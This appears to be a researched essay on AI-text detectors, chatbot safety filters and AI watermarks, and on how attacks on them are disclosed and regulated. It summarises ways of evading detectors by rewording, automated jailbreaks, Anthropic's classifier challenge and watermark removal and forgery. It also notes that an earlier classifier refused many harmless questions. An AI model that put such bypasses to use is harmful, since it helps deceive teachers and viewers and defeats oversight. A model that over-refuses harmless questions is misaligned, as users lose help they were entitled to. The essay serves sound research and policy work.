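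Many detectors at the time measured how predictable each word was to a language model. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays. The detectors flagged 12% of the reworked essays, a smaller share than of the candidates' own versions. Simplifying the American essays raised their flagged share to 57%.

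The study was small, as its authors acknowledged, and most of the detectors relied on an old model, GPT-2. The two groups of writers also differed in age and in what they wrote about. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that it had found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also describes anecdotal reports of similar mistakes about autistic writers. The bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that the writing of non-native writers of Czech was on average less predictable than that of native writers.

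### How detectors do now

The best commercial detectors are much better than those of 2023. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and two others on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on AI versions of them. They used the same passages to choose the best threshold for each kind of text, which slightly inflates the detectors' results. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors at their default settings on 495 passages by well-known authors, on AI text written from a plain request, and on AI text imitating one of those authors.

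The most relevant evidence for students comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran detectors on applications to an American master's programme, including three years from before ChatGPT, when any flag was almost certainly a false positive. The false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who submitted English test scores. This suggests that the strongest detectors have largely overcome the bias reported in 2023, at least for people fluent enough to apply to such a programme.

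In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested published abstracts and ran AI rewrites of them through commercial software that disguises AI text.

| Test | Human text flagged, Pangram | Human text flagged, GPTZero | AI text missed, Pangram | AI text missed, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, by type of text | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2% | 0–7% |
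| Isley and colleagues, per applicant | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Epoch AI, plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | 0% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues, disguised text | 0% | 0% | 97–99% | 96% |

Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 false flags in every 10,000 essays. Jabarian and Imas had found a year earlier that Pangram held up well against a different product for disguising AI text, so resistance to one such product is weak evidence of resistance to the next.

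Other detectors are far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native writers before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. After a human editor polished the manuscripts, some detectors became more likely to flag them as AI-written and others less likely. Detectors can also become less accurate as new AI models appear. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the best open-source detector caught almost all the AI-written reviews in an easy set, but only a little over 70% in a harder set that used newer AI models.

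Whether a flag is an error can depend on the institution's rules. When an AI model reworked the 2013–2015 abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. Those flags are correct if a university bans AI, but they are false accusations if it allows students to polish their own writing with AI. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest users face more risk than students who disguise AI text. The comparison is a little unfair because they asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar. However, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that even extremely minor edits by one AI model led commercial detectors to flag between 32% and 65% of human texts.

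### Filters on chatbots

AI companies use both classifiers and training to keep their chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past these filters. In July 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about an automated method for doing so, shortly before publishing it with code. The companies blocked the examples in the paper and said they were working on stronger defences, but the method could produce new examples. The team argued that any dedicated group could have discovered it. Even if that was true, the code helped people who could run a program but not write one, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe worry about most.

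In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new set of classifiers. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them using the same approach on every level. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total and described the successful approaches only by type. An earlier version of the classifiers had held up better in testing, but it refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic considered it impractical. Outside such contests, companies differ in which reports of such attacks they accept.

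### Showing errors and showing bypasses

Liang and colleagues also reported a way to evade the detectors. When they had ChatGPT rework college application essays it had written, the highest detection rate among the seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%. They published their prompts, data and code.

The bias result and the bypass help different people. A teacher who learns that detectors flagged 61% of essays by honest exam candidates can stop treating a flag as proof before anyone repairs the detector. A student who wants to cheat gains little from that figure, except perhaps an excuse. The bypass method helps that student immediately, but the teacher needs to know only that a bypass exists and how often it works.

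The researchers couldn't explain the bias without revealing that detectors are more likely to flag predictable wording, and a cheating student could use that information to avoid detection. Revealing it did little harm because the way such detectors worked was already public knowledge.

There is also little reason to embargo a false-positive rate, since very few people could misuse it and every week of delay may bring more false accusations. It still makes sense to send the operator a draft so it can check the test, as Hönig and colleagues did with the Glaze team.

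Publishing error rates can do harm if people apply them to the wrong tool. A university that reads only the 2023 study might drop a detector that no longer has the problem and leave its staff to judge essays by instinct. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which of 100 essays were AI-written. Given an AI essay and a human one, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, far below the accuracy of commercial detectors. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Detector makers can also update their products without notice, so Epoch AI lists the exact versions it tested.

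As with tools that remove watermarks, a researcher who finds a bypass can privately give the operator samples for retraining and publish only the detector's version and the share of texts that got through. Karr and colleagues also named the product they used to disguise AI text. That probably helped few cheating students, since companies sell such products openly. But a university deciding whether to trust a detector could have learned as much from the failure rate alone.

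## Rules and reporting channels for researchers

Researchers who want to share samples privately with an operator need somewhere to send them. More than a third of AI companies publish no way to report a flaw, and others reject reports about tricking their models.

### Who accepts reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from the product lists of the market-research firm Gartner. They searched the standard contact files that websites publish for security reports, the main platforms for bug bounties (schemes that pay people who report flaws) and search engines, then checked each company's own site. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%) and only an email address or similar contact for another 21. About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty.

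Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI. The researchers counted how often those companies' rules accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its public interface) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misjudges them) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
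| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Adversarial examples are the study's closest category to attacks on safety tools, because many removal attacks slightly alter a file so that a detector or classifier misjudges it. The category's 80% acceptance rate is based on only five mentions among 264 companies. No category names watermarks, signed metadata or image matching, so a researcher with a watermark attack would usually have to guess where it belongs.

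Companies gave several reasons for excluding certain flaws from bug bounties. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour suit bounties badly because they are not flaws "that can be fixed directly". Google's first point doesn't apply to forged watermarks, which can harm a photographer who has never used the company's product. OpenAI's reason does apply, since a company often can't repair a watermark on files already in circulation. That is a reason not to pay for a report, but the company still has good reason to read it, because it could warn people who rely on the detector.

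Eight companies, including OpenAI, exclude some or all AI problems from their bounties but accept reports of them through a separate form or mailbox, without payment. A company whose published rules don't mention AI may still act on such reports. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has no published rules on AI but has repaired prompt-injection flaws. Piao and colleagues could study only what companies publish, and only up to August 2025. More than 15 companies had already updated their AI rules that year, so the share of companies whose rules mention AI is probably higher now.

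The sample also leaves out many operators of safety tools, because they don't sell AI products. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice about its Take It Down service and got no answer, and Nikon seems to have learned of its camera's flaw from a public forum or journalists. A study of the organizations that run image matching and signed metadata might well find even fewer channels.

### One flaw, many recipients

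Removal attacks often work on several companies' watermarks, so a conscientious researcher may have to report the same attack to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors.

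Recipients told the team that they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, because this determines how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question. In the MarkNull case, the code was already public when the researchers wrote that they would tell Google, so that fact would have been the most important line in the report.

The team built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the ordinary process and sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or submitting it can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this, a serious gap for anyone who studies PhotoDNA. For other reports, the form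 has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a standard file that the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default, the server keeps no copy.

FLARE-AI follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, which called for a dependable way for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the form, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting to it. This is progress, but FLARE-AI is still an early demonstration, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to faster repairs.

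It also makes oversharing easier. Longpre and colleagues accept that gathering reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers, which is partly why they don't store them. But each extra recipient could also leak a report. Someone who has found a way to forge one company's watermark could send the working method to that company alone, and send the others only the type of attack and its success rate.

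### Promises not to punish researchers

Testing a watermark usually requires an account with the company that makes it. The company can close the account or sue for breach of its terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research, and that Congress encourages protection for people who look for security flaws but not for those who study AI safety.

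*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from liability if they followed established disclosure practice. A technical safe harbour would protect them from having their accounts closed. The most important condition of the legal safe harbour was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Under the definitions that Meta and Anthropic used at the time, the company was the only judge.

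The technical promise matters a good deal for watermarks. Cao and colleagues had to ask Gemini whether SynthID was still present, so Google could have ended their test by closing an account. An ordinary abuse filter might close it without anyone at the company knowing about the research, since repeatedly submitting altered copies of the same picture looks just like an attack.

Safe-harbour clauses are now common in company policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and 18% of the others, or about one in five of all 264 companies. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour builds partly on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research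 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, which covers the firm's older clause for security research, only partly settles who judges good faith. It rules out research done for extortion and refers disagreements to "common security research best practices". That is better than leaving the decision entirely to the company, but it does not provide a neutral person to make it.

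A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a camera maker's promise wouldn't stop a lawsuit from the firm that issues its certificates. Researchers should also check that the promise covers publication as well as testing. In the SDMI case, the legal threat came only when Felten's team prepared to publish.

### What conferences ask for

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the UnMarker paper appeared, has told authors in recent calls for papers that giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. The ends of that range match the deadlines of CERT/CC (45 days) and Project Zero (90 days). Authors must explain in the submitted paper what they have done or will do about a flaw, but they need not have told the vendor before submitting.

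Peer review usually gives an operator plenty of time to respond to a flaw before the paper is presented. If a researcher reports the flaw on the day she submits her paper and the conference takes place eight months later, the operator has far more than 90 days. But if she also posts the paper online that day, as AI researchers often do, the operator gets no advance warning. Programme committees don't control preprints, so the conference's rule protects users only if she delays the preprint too.

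Conferences also increasingly expect authors to share their code and data. Since 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium has expected authors to do this by default and to justify anything they withhold. LightShed appeared there that year with its code available only by email, so the policy evidently allows some exceptions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, encourages authors to release code but doesn't let reviewers reject a paper merely for lacking it, unless the code is central to the contribution. Its checklist also includes a question about how authors will prevent misuse of any high-risk models or data they release.

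The NeurIPS exception is awkward for anyone who builds a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing methods. A benchmark of watermark attacks isn't much use unless other people can run it, but releasing it also gives everyone a collection of removal tools. An author can ease this conflict by giving reviewers a private copy, which lets them check the results without a public release.

### Two benchmarks in 2026

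*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) tested signed metadata and three academic watermarks on 12,000 AI-made images, recordings and videos, each altered in six ways. With detectors set to wrongly flag one unmarked file in 1,000, Gaussian Shading, the sturdiest watermark, was still detectable in 86% of files after ordinary edits and reposting, but in only 24% after attacks designed to remove it.

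They notified the designers of the affected schemes before releasing the benchmark and held back the strongest removal settings for 90 days. They also offered reviewers an anonymised copy on request. However, their reproducibility section lists all the alteration settings among the contents of an accompanying archive. Both statements can be true only if the archive stays closed during the 90 days or omits the strongest settings. Either way, other researchers have to wait before they can check everything.

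The delay probably didn't protect much. The benchmark used removal methods that other researchers had already published, and the watermark designs are public too, so a skilled attacker could have tried different settings until something worked. The delay did give the designers time to warn people.

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on text watermarks. The team, at Zhejiang University in China, plans to release its framework, including the code that runs the attacks, but warns against gathering "turnkey high-risk assets" in one place. It singles out the information that some attacks recover about a watermark's hidden preferences. Someone who has that information can remove the watermark from other texts or forge it without having to recover the information again.

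The results support treating removal and forgery differently. In one test, the detector for SynthID-Text recognised 192 of 200 passages. After another AI model rewrote them, 178 no longer showed the mark, and 170 of those also passed an automatic quality check. Anyone with a chatbot can rewrite text, so withholding the framework would do little to prevent removal. Forgery was much harder. Against the common design that favours part of the vocabulary, one method almost always failed. With another, the detector identified 98–100% of the forged texts as watermarked, but only 47–64% also passed the quality check. Producing 100 texts with that method took about 20,000 probes of the watermarked model and more than 11 hours.

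The release plan only partly follows this logic. It excludes the recovered information unless the redistribution terms permit its release, so the decision depends on licensing rather than danger. Releasing information recovered from a watermark that the researchers set up themselves harms nobody, because no one relies on that key. But information recovered from a company's working watermark could allow forgeries for as long as the company keeps using the key, even if the licence permits its release.

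Researchers have drawn the line in quite different places:

| Work | Notice before publication | What the public received | What the researchers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer on Titan, 2024 | Amazon, which changed Titan first | Full account and attack code | Little or nothing |
| Hawkes and colleagues on image codes, 2024 | NCMEC, which did not reply | Paper | Code and trained models, except for vetted requests |
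| LightShed, 2025 | The researchers say they followed disclosure protocols | Paper | Code, except for requests by email |
| MarkNull, 2026 | Google, which the researchers said they would tell | Paper, code, trained model and samples | Nothing significant |
| Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026 | Designers of the schemes | Overall results | Strongest settings, for 90 days |
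| Li and colleagues, 2026 | None mentioned in the ethics appendix | Paper, with framework code planned | Recovered watermark information, unless its terms allow release |

HiddenLayer's full release is the easiest to defend because Amazon had already changed Titan. MarkNull's release is the hardest to defend because its trained model works on a widely used watermark, and it isn't clear that Google had time to respond first.

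### American law on bypassing protection

The law behind the 2001 letter to Felten, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is still in force. It forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain uses, on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. The current exemptions, which took effect on 28 October 2024, include one for good-faith security research on computer programs (Library of Congress, 2024).

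In the same round, the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on generative AI, but for a reason fairly favourable to researchers. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office's Suzy Wilson said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Testing an AI system needs no exemption if it doesn't break the law, but an official's reading of a law gives weaker protection than a written exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some techniques may still bring liability under section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, especially if the researcher breaks encryption for a purpose other than security.

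The legal risk probably depends on what the researcher has to break into. A watermark doesn't stop anybody from viewing a picture, so removing one from a test image is unlikely to count as bypassing an access control. Extracting a signing key from a camera, or a hash function from a locked phone, might count. The purpose also matters. Testing whether someone can forge a signature is fairly clearly security research, but measuring whether a classifier is unfair to non-native writers may not be, even if both require breaking into the same kind of software.

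The exemptions also cover only the act of bypassing protection. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools made for that purpose, and the Librarian can't waive that ban. A researcher could therefore be free to carry out an attack but not to publish the program. An early example is Dmitry Sklyarov, who later extracted the key from Canon's cameras. The FBI arrested him in Las Vegas in 2001 over software that his employer, ElcomSoft, sold for removing the protection on Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company in 2002.

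On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The security exemption should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of new or wider exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to send evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

### Bans on removing labels

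China's labelling rules apply more directly, since they protect the labels themselves. Article 10 bans "maliciously" tampering with labels and supplying tools for it. A scientist who strips labels from her own test files to see whether a platform detects the change therefore has a good argument that she isn't acting maliciously. Her position is weaker if she publishes a program that anyone can run, because she can foresee that some users will be malicious.

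MarkSec, a planned release from Zhejiang University, shows how hard this line is to draw. It contains working removal and forgery attacks, but the team ran them on freely available models with watermarks it had added itself. That looks like ordinary research. A similar program aimed at the labels of a popular Chinese app would be riskier, although the code might differ very little. California's governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks in September 2026, so the question now arises outside China too.

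The EU's Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must avoid stripping metadata from files that users give to their AI systems, and must forbid users from removing or tampering with it. Both rules allow exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. The measure also bars signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks, with no exception for research.

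That last rule poses little risk to university researchers, since they don't sign the Code. It poses more risk to a signatory's own research staff. The rule covers tools that a company places or makes available "on the market", which under the AI Act means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Publishing a paper that reports a success rate is surely allowed. Releasing a removal tool for download from a company's laboratory is less clearly allowed, although other companies may need just such a tool to train a trace detector.

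Another gap in the exception is that it mentions only metadata, so a company could also forbid users to tamper with its watermark, without exempting researchers, and still comply with the Code. A researcher who opened an account to make test pictures would then break the company's terms by tampering with the watermark.

### What the Code gives researchers

The Code helps researchers most by giving them access to detectors. Signatories must always let independent researchers use their detectors for free, "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Signatories that restrict their plain-text detectors must still admit verified researchers. Under these terms, Cao and colleagues could have tested SynthID on thousands of pictures instead of 20.

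Other clauses favor restricting access. Measure 2.1.3(h) requires signatories to protect their detectors where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, and Measure 3.3 encourages rate limits. A researcher developing an attack makes the same queries as an attacker. The volume guarantee appears in a passage about fees, so a company might read it as a promise not to charge and still slow down a suspicious user. Companies could satisfy both the volume guarantee and these clauses by checking researchers' identities and then lifting the limits for them.

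Measure 3.3 lets signatories decide which attacks are plausible in practice when they test their marks, so publishing an attack with its measured cost makes it harder for a company to leave that attack out of its tests. Measure 3.5(f) encourages but does not require signatories to run or join exercises in which experts try to defeat the marks.

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a reporting rule. It requires signatories to monitor "substantiated" shortcomings that relevant third parties report and to take appropriate corrective action, so they can't properly ignore a well-documented attack. However, the Code's section for AI providers doesn't require a contact address, a deadline for replying or a date after which the researcher may publish. It also doesn't promise to protect the person who reports. "Substantiated" presumably means more than one altered picture, so a researcher would do well to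 send the tested files, the number tested, the detector version and the success rate.

There is also no official threshold to compare those results with. Signatories test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest that a mark should remain detectable in 70% of files after six standard alterations, with at most one false alarm in 10,000. They say a combination of techniques meets this standard unless someone uses a dedicated removal attack. But the detection rates they report allow one false alarm in 1,000, ten times the proposed limit, so they haven't yet shown that anything meets the standard.

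### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law may provide the missing channel for some tools. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to have a process for coordinated disclosure. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from 11 December 2027. The Act clearly covers a camera that signs photographs and a validator that a company sells as an app. It probably doesn't cover a watermark detector that exists only as a website, unless some product needs the detector to work. It is also unlikely to cover the free services that NCMEC runs for victims.

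The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A researcher's private report doesn't trigger these deadlines by itself, because a flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously.

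Even malicious use of forged provenance might not count as exploitation under the Act, which defines exploitation as something that happens in a system without its owner's permission. That definition fits someone who breaks into another person's computer, but a forger who tricks a camera into signing a fake photograph normally owns the camera. Read literally, the definition would exclude a forgery like the one on the Nikon Z6III, however many people the picture deceived.

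## What operators and regulators did after attacks were published

A company whose tool fails can usually withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew its AI-text classifier within six months of releasing it, Apple abandoned its plan to match photographs on people's devices, and Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates. No law required any of those tools. The EU now requires marks on AI output, so a company that sells there must keep adding them even after someone shows how to remove them. Since 2 December 2026, the requirement has covered older systems as well as new ones.

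An operator that extends a watermark after a published attack may have ignored the attack, judged it unimportant or decided on the extension long before it. The order of events doesn't show which, so the reasons companies gave and the scope of what they launched matter more.

### OpenAI's text watermark

By August 2024 OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year, but staff disagreed about releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said that the watermark survived light paraphrasing but that people could defeat it by translating a text or having another AI model reword it. It also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI for help with writing. The Journal reported a commercial worry too, as nearly 30% of users in a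 company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark text after all. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, only in the EU, and that customers who build on its models could opt in.

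The weakness that OpenAI had named in 2024 remained. Rijo (2026) gives the company's own test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text, caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Suppose 10,000 passages are checked and 1,000 of them are watermarked ChatGPT text. If those 1,000 are unedited, the detector flags 800 correctly and 90 wrongly, so about a tenth of the flags are false. If a quarter of their words have been changed, it flags 170 correctly and still flags 90 wrongly, so about a third of the flags are false.

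The law explains the change better than the risk of tampering, which should have held the watermark back in 2026 too if it had been the decisive reason in 2024. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* linked the plan to extend watermarks to text with the company's commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. In September, its help page *EU AI Act* still listed watermarks for images and audio only. The October announcement came two months before the deadline for older systems, and the automatic marking covers only the region where the law applies. The law also removes much of the commercial objection, because rivals in the EU have to mark their text too.

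The mark's limited scope probably leaves a bigger gap than any removal attack. ChatGPT doesn't mark text it writes for somebody in Brazil or for a business customer that hasn't opted in, so a person who wants unmarked text may not need to remove a mark.

### SynthID at OpenAI and Nvidia

Nvidia agreed in 2025 to use Google's SynthID watermark on video from its Cosmos models. Aloshdenny later published code that he said could strip or insert the watermark. About five weeks after that, on 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its images would carry SynthID too. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July.

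OpenAI was using its watermark before it announced it, Ali (2026) found in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, although the timing of the announcement makes it look as though OpenAI adopted a watermark that somebody had just broken. Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute, took 200 pictures from OpenAI's newest image generator that people had posted on X in late April and ran them through OpenAI's public checker. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April carried the mark, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. Ali couldn't tell whether the other 19 were made before the change or had lost their mark.

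OpenAI was therefore adding SynthID within about two weeks of the April claim. A company can hardly choose, test and install another firm's watermark that quickly, so OpenAI almost certainly made the decision before the claim. It could still have paused in response, but evidently didn't.

That doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI ignored the attack. It wanted a second signal because people easily lose the metadata by accident, and an attack that needs special software and some effort hardly weakens that reason. OpenAI's checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, because people can strip the signals. This is the right policy if removal attacks work, but it doesn't help against forgery, because the checker treats a mark it finds as confirmation that OpenAI's tools made the picture. Aloshdenny claimed to be able to insert the mark, but there was no published evidence that this worked,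 so OpenAI had little to act on.

Cao and colleagues' successful removal test in August was stronger evidence, yet Google opened its detector to the public two months later. Google also updated the detector that month, after Full Fact complained about a different problem, false positives. Amazon and Nikon had also acted quickly when somebody showed that their systems would confirm something false. Three cases don't prove a rule, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a false positive has an identifiable victim who complains, whereas nobody knows to complain about a picture after a successful removal.

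### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic's watermark became public in August 2026 through an update to its help pages. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, took the lack of a product announcement as a sign that the company was complying with a rule, not launching a feature. On 14 August, Anthropic then confirmed in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it was watermarking text to comply with the AI Act, and said that about 190 organisations had signed the Code.

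The method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key to choose among next words that would work equally well. Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI. OpenAI later held back its own version.

Where only one word is right, the watermark can't affect the choice, so factual passages and computer code carry less of it. Short texts may carry too little to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) identified heavy rewriting as a limit, along with possible positive results when Claude has only proofread or translated a person's writing. Anthropic considers light proofreading unlikely to leave a detectable signal. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so if a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude put it into English, the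 translation will probably test positive. The detector can't distinguish it from an essay that Claude invented.

Anthropic also says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, while replacing every word will. It gives no detection rates for edits between those extremes. OpenAI's 17% comes from a different watermark, but it suggests that detection may fail long before anyone has rewritten the whole text.

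Within days of Anthropic announcing its watermark, people were offering tools to remove it, and Anthropic later added the watermark to models it had released before August. Many of those tools didn't work, so this decision is weak evidence that the company disregards attacks. Anthropic also marks text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. It has been more cautious with the detector, which is in a private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The preview is for bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers, news organisations and independent researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI is also offering its detector to researchers first.

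### Three versions of the European Code

Both companies were following rules that the drafters had revised twice in half a year. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in December 2025 and the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in March 2026. The final text came out in June.

| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | June 2026 final text |
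|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Signed metadata and a watermark, with logs or perceptual hashes where those fall short | Signed metadata and a watermark, plus a public watermark on images, audio and video; logs and hashes optional | Signed metadata and a watermark; a watermark alone for free-form text; logs and hashes optional |
| Robustness | Tests against five named kinds of attack; rate limits on detectors required | The same five, with attack success rate as a measure; rate limits required | Four of the five; no attack success rate; rate limits encouraged |
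| Classifiers for unmarked content | Required of companies whose models others build on | Optional | Optional, and "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's standard |
| Access to detectors | Free to users and other interested parties | Free to users, people who see the content and others with a legitimate interest | Free to the public, but companies may limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts |

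Attack research had influenced the Code before the first draft appeared. The December list of attacks (copying, removal, regeneration, modification and amortisation) uses the researchers' terms. In an amortisation attack, somebody does the hard work once and reuses it to attack many files with little extra effort. The drafters also held from the start that no single technique was enough, citing public consultation and expert advice in December and scientific reports in the later versions. None of the three versions mentions a particular published attack in its rules for AI providers, so the influence seems to have come from the field as a whole.

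The SynthID code was released in April, between the March draft and the final text. If individual disclosures made the rules stricter, the final text should be stricter than the draft, but it is mostly looser. It no longer has a separate measure of attack success or lists amortisation, and it lets a company judge robustness across all its layers together. The two drafts required companies to act on attacks that independent researchers reported, while the final text requires action only on "substantiated" compliance shortcomings.

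The final text added a ban on signatories offering tools for defeating the marks. The timing is consistent with a response to the April release, but the drafters didn't link the two, and the ban wouldn't have stopped a lone developer who hadn't signed.

The chairs explained one group of changes in March, when Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act. This is a better explanation than any attack for why logs and classifiers became optional. The judgement that classifiers were immature appeared only in June, after the classifier requirement had been dropped.

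One change in the March draft does seem to address the needs of people who attack watermarks. Under the December draft, signatories had to forbid anyone from removing their marks, without exception, so a researcher who removed a watermark to test it would have broken the company's terms. The March draft exempted removal to test a mark's security. The final text limited both the ban and the exemption to metadata.

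The treatment of text changed most. In December the drafters wanted a watermark on all text, logs where the watermark fell short, and a signed certificate that users could download as proof of origin. By June only the watermark remained, and only for text over 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues justified the restricted detectors by citing the lower reliability and robustness of text watermarks, which is roughly what OpenAI had said in 2024. In this case, the known weaknesses of text watermarks probably did shape the rules, by reducing what companies have to do.

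The drafters also dropped the public watermark from the required layers. Anyone could have read it and used it to find the right detector, but the drafters had acknowledged in the March draft that it offered no security guarantees. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and a public watermark is still one of several ways they can do so, as long as it doesn't weaken the other watermarks or create new risks of misuse.

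### What a legal deadline leaves open

EU legislators decided in 2024 that companies must mark AI output, and the chairs had until August 2026 to work out how. An attack published during the drafting could change only the method. A company that now learns of an attack still has to mark its output. It could leave the EU market, which would cost far more than running a weak watermark, or risk a fine. Otherwise it can improve the mark, add another, restrict access to the detector or publish warnings about its limits.

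The final text requires a new detector to still read old marks, which makes replacing a watermark harder than it would have been under the drafts. The drafts dealt only with companies that closed or stopped offering a detector, and would have required them to hand it to the authorities.

Combining metadata with a watermark protects mainly against accidents such as screenshots. Anyone trying to hide a picture's origin will delete the metadata, leaving only the watermark to detect. If an attack cuts watermark detection to 20%, the two layers together also catch about 20%. An extra layer also gives forgers another target, because they can fool a checker that accepts either signal by faking whichever is easier. The final text reduces this problem by requiring detectors to report which signal they found, as far as technically feasible.

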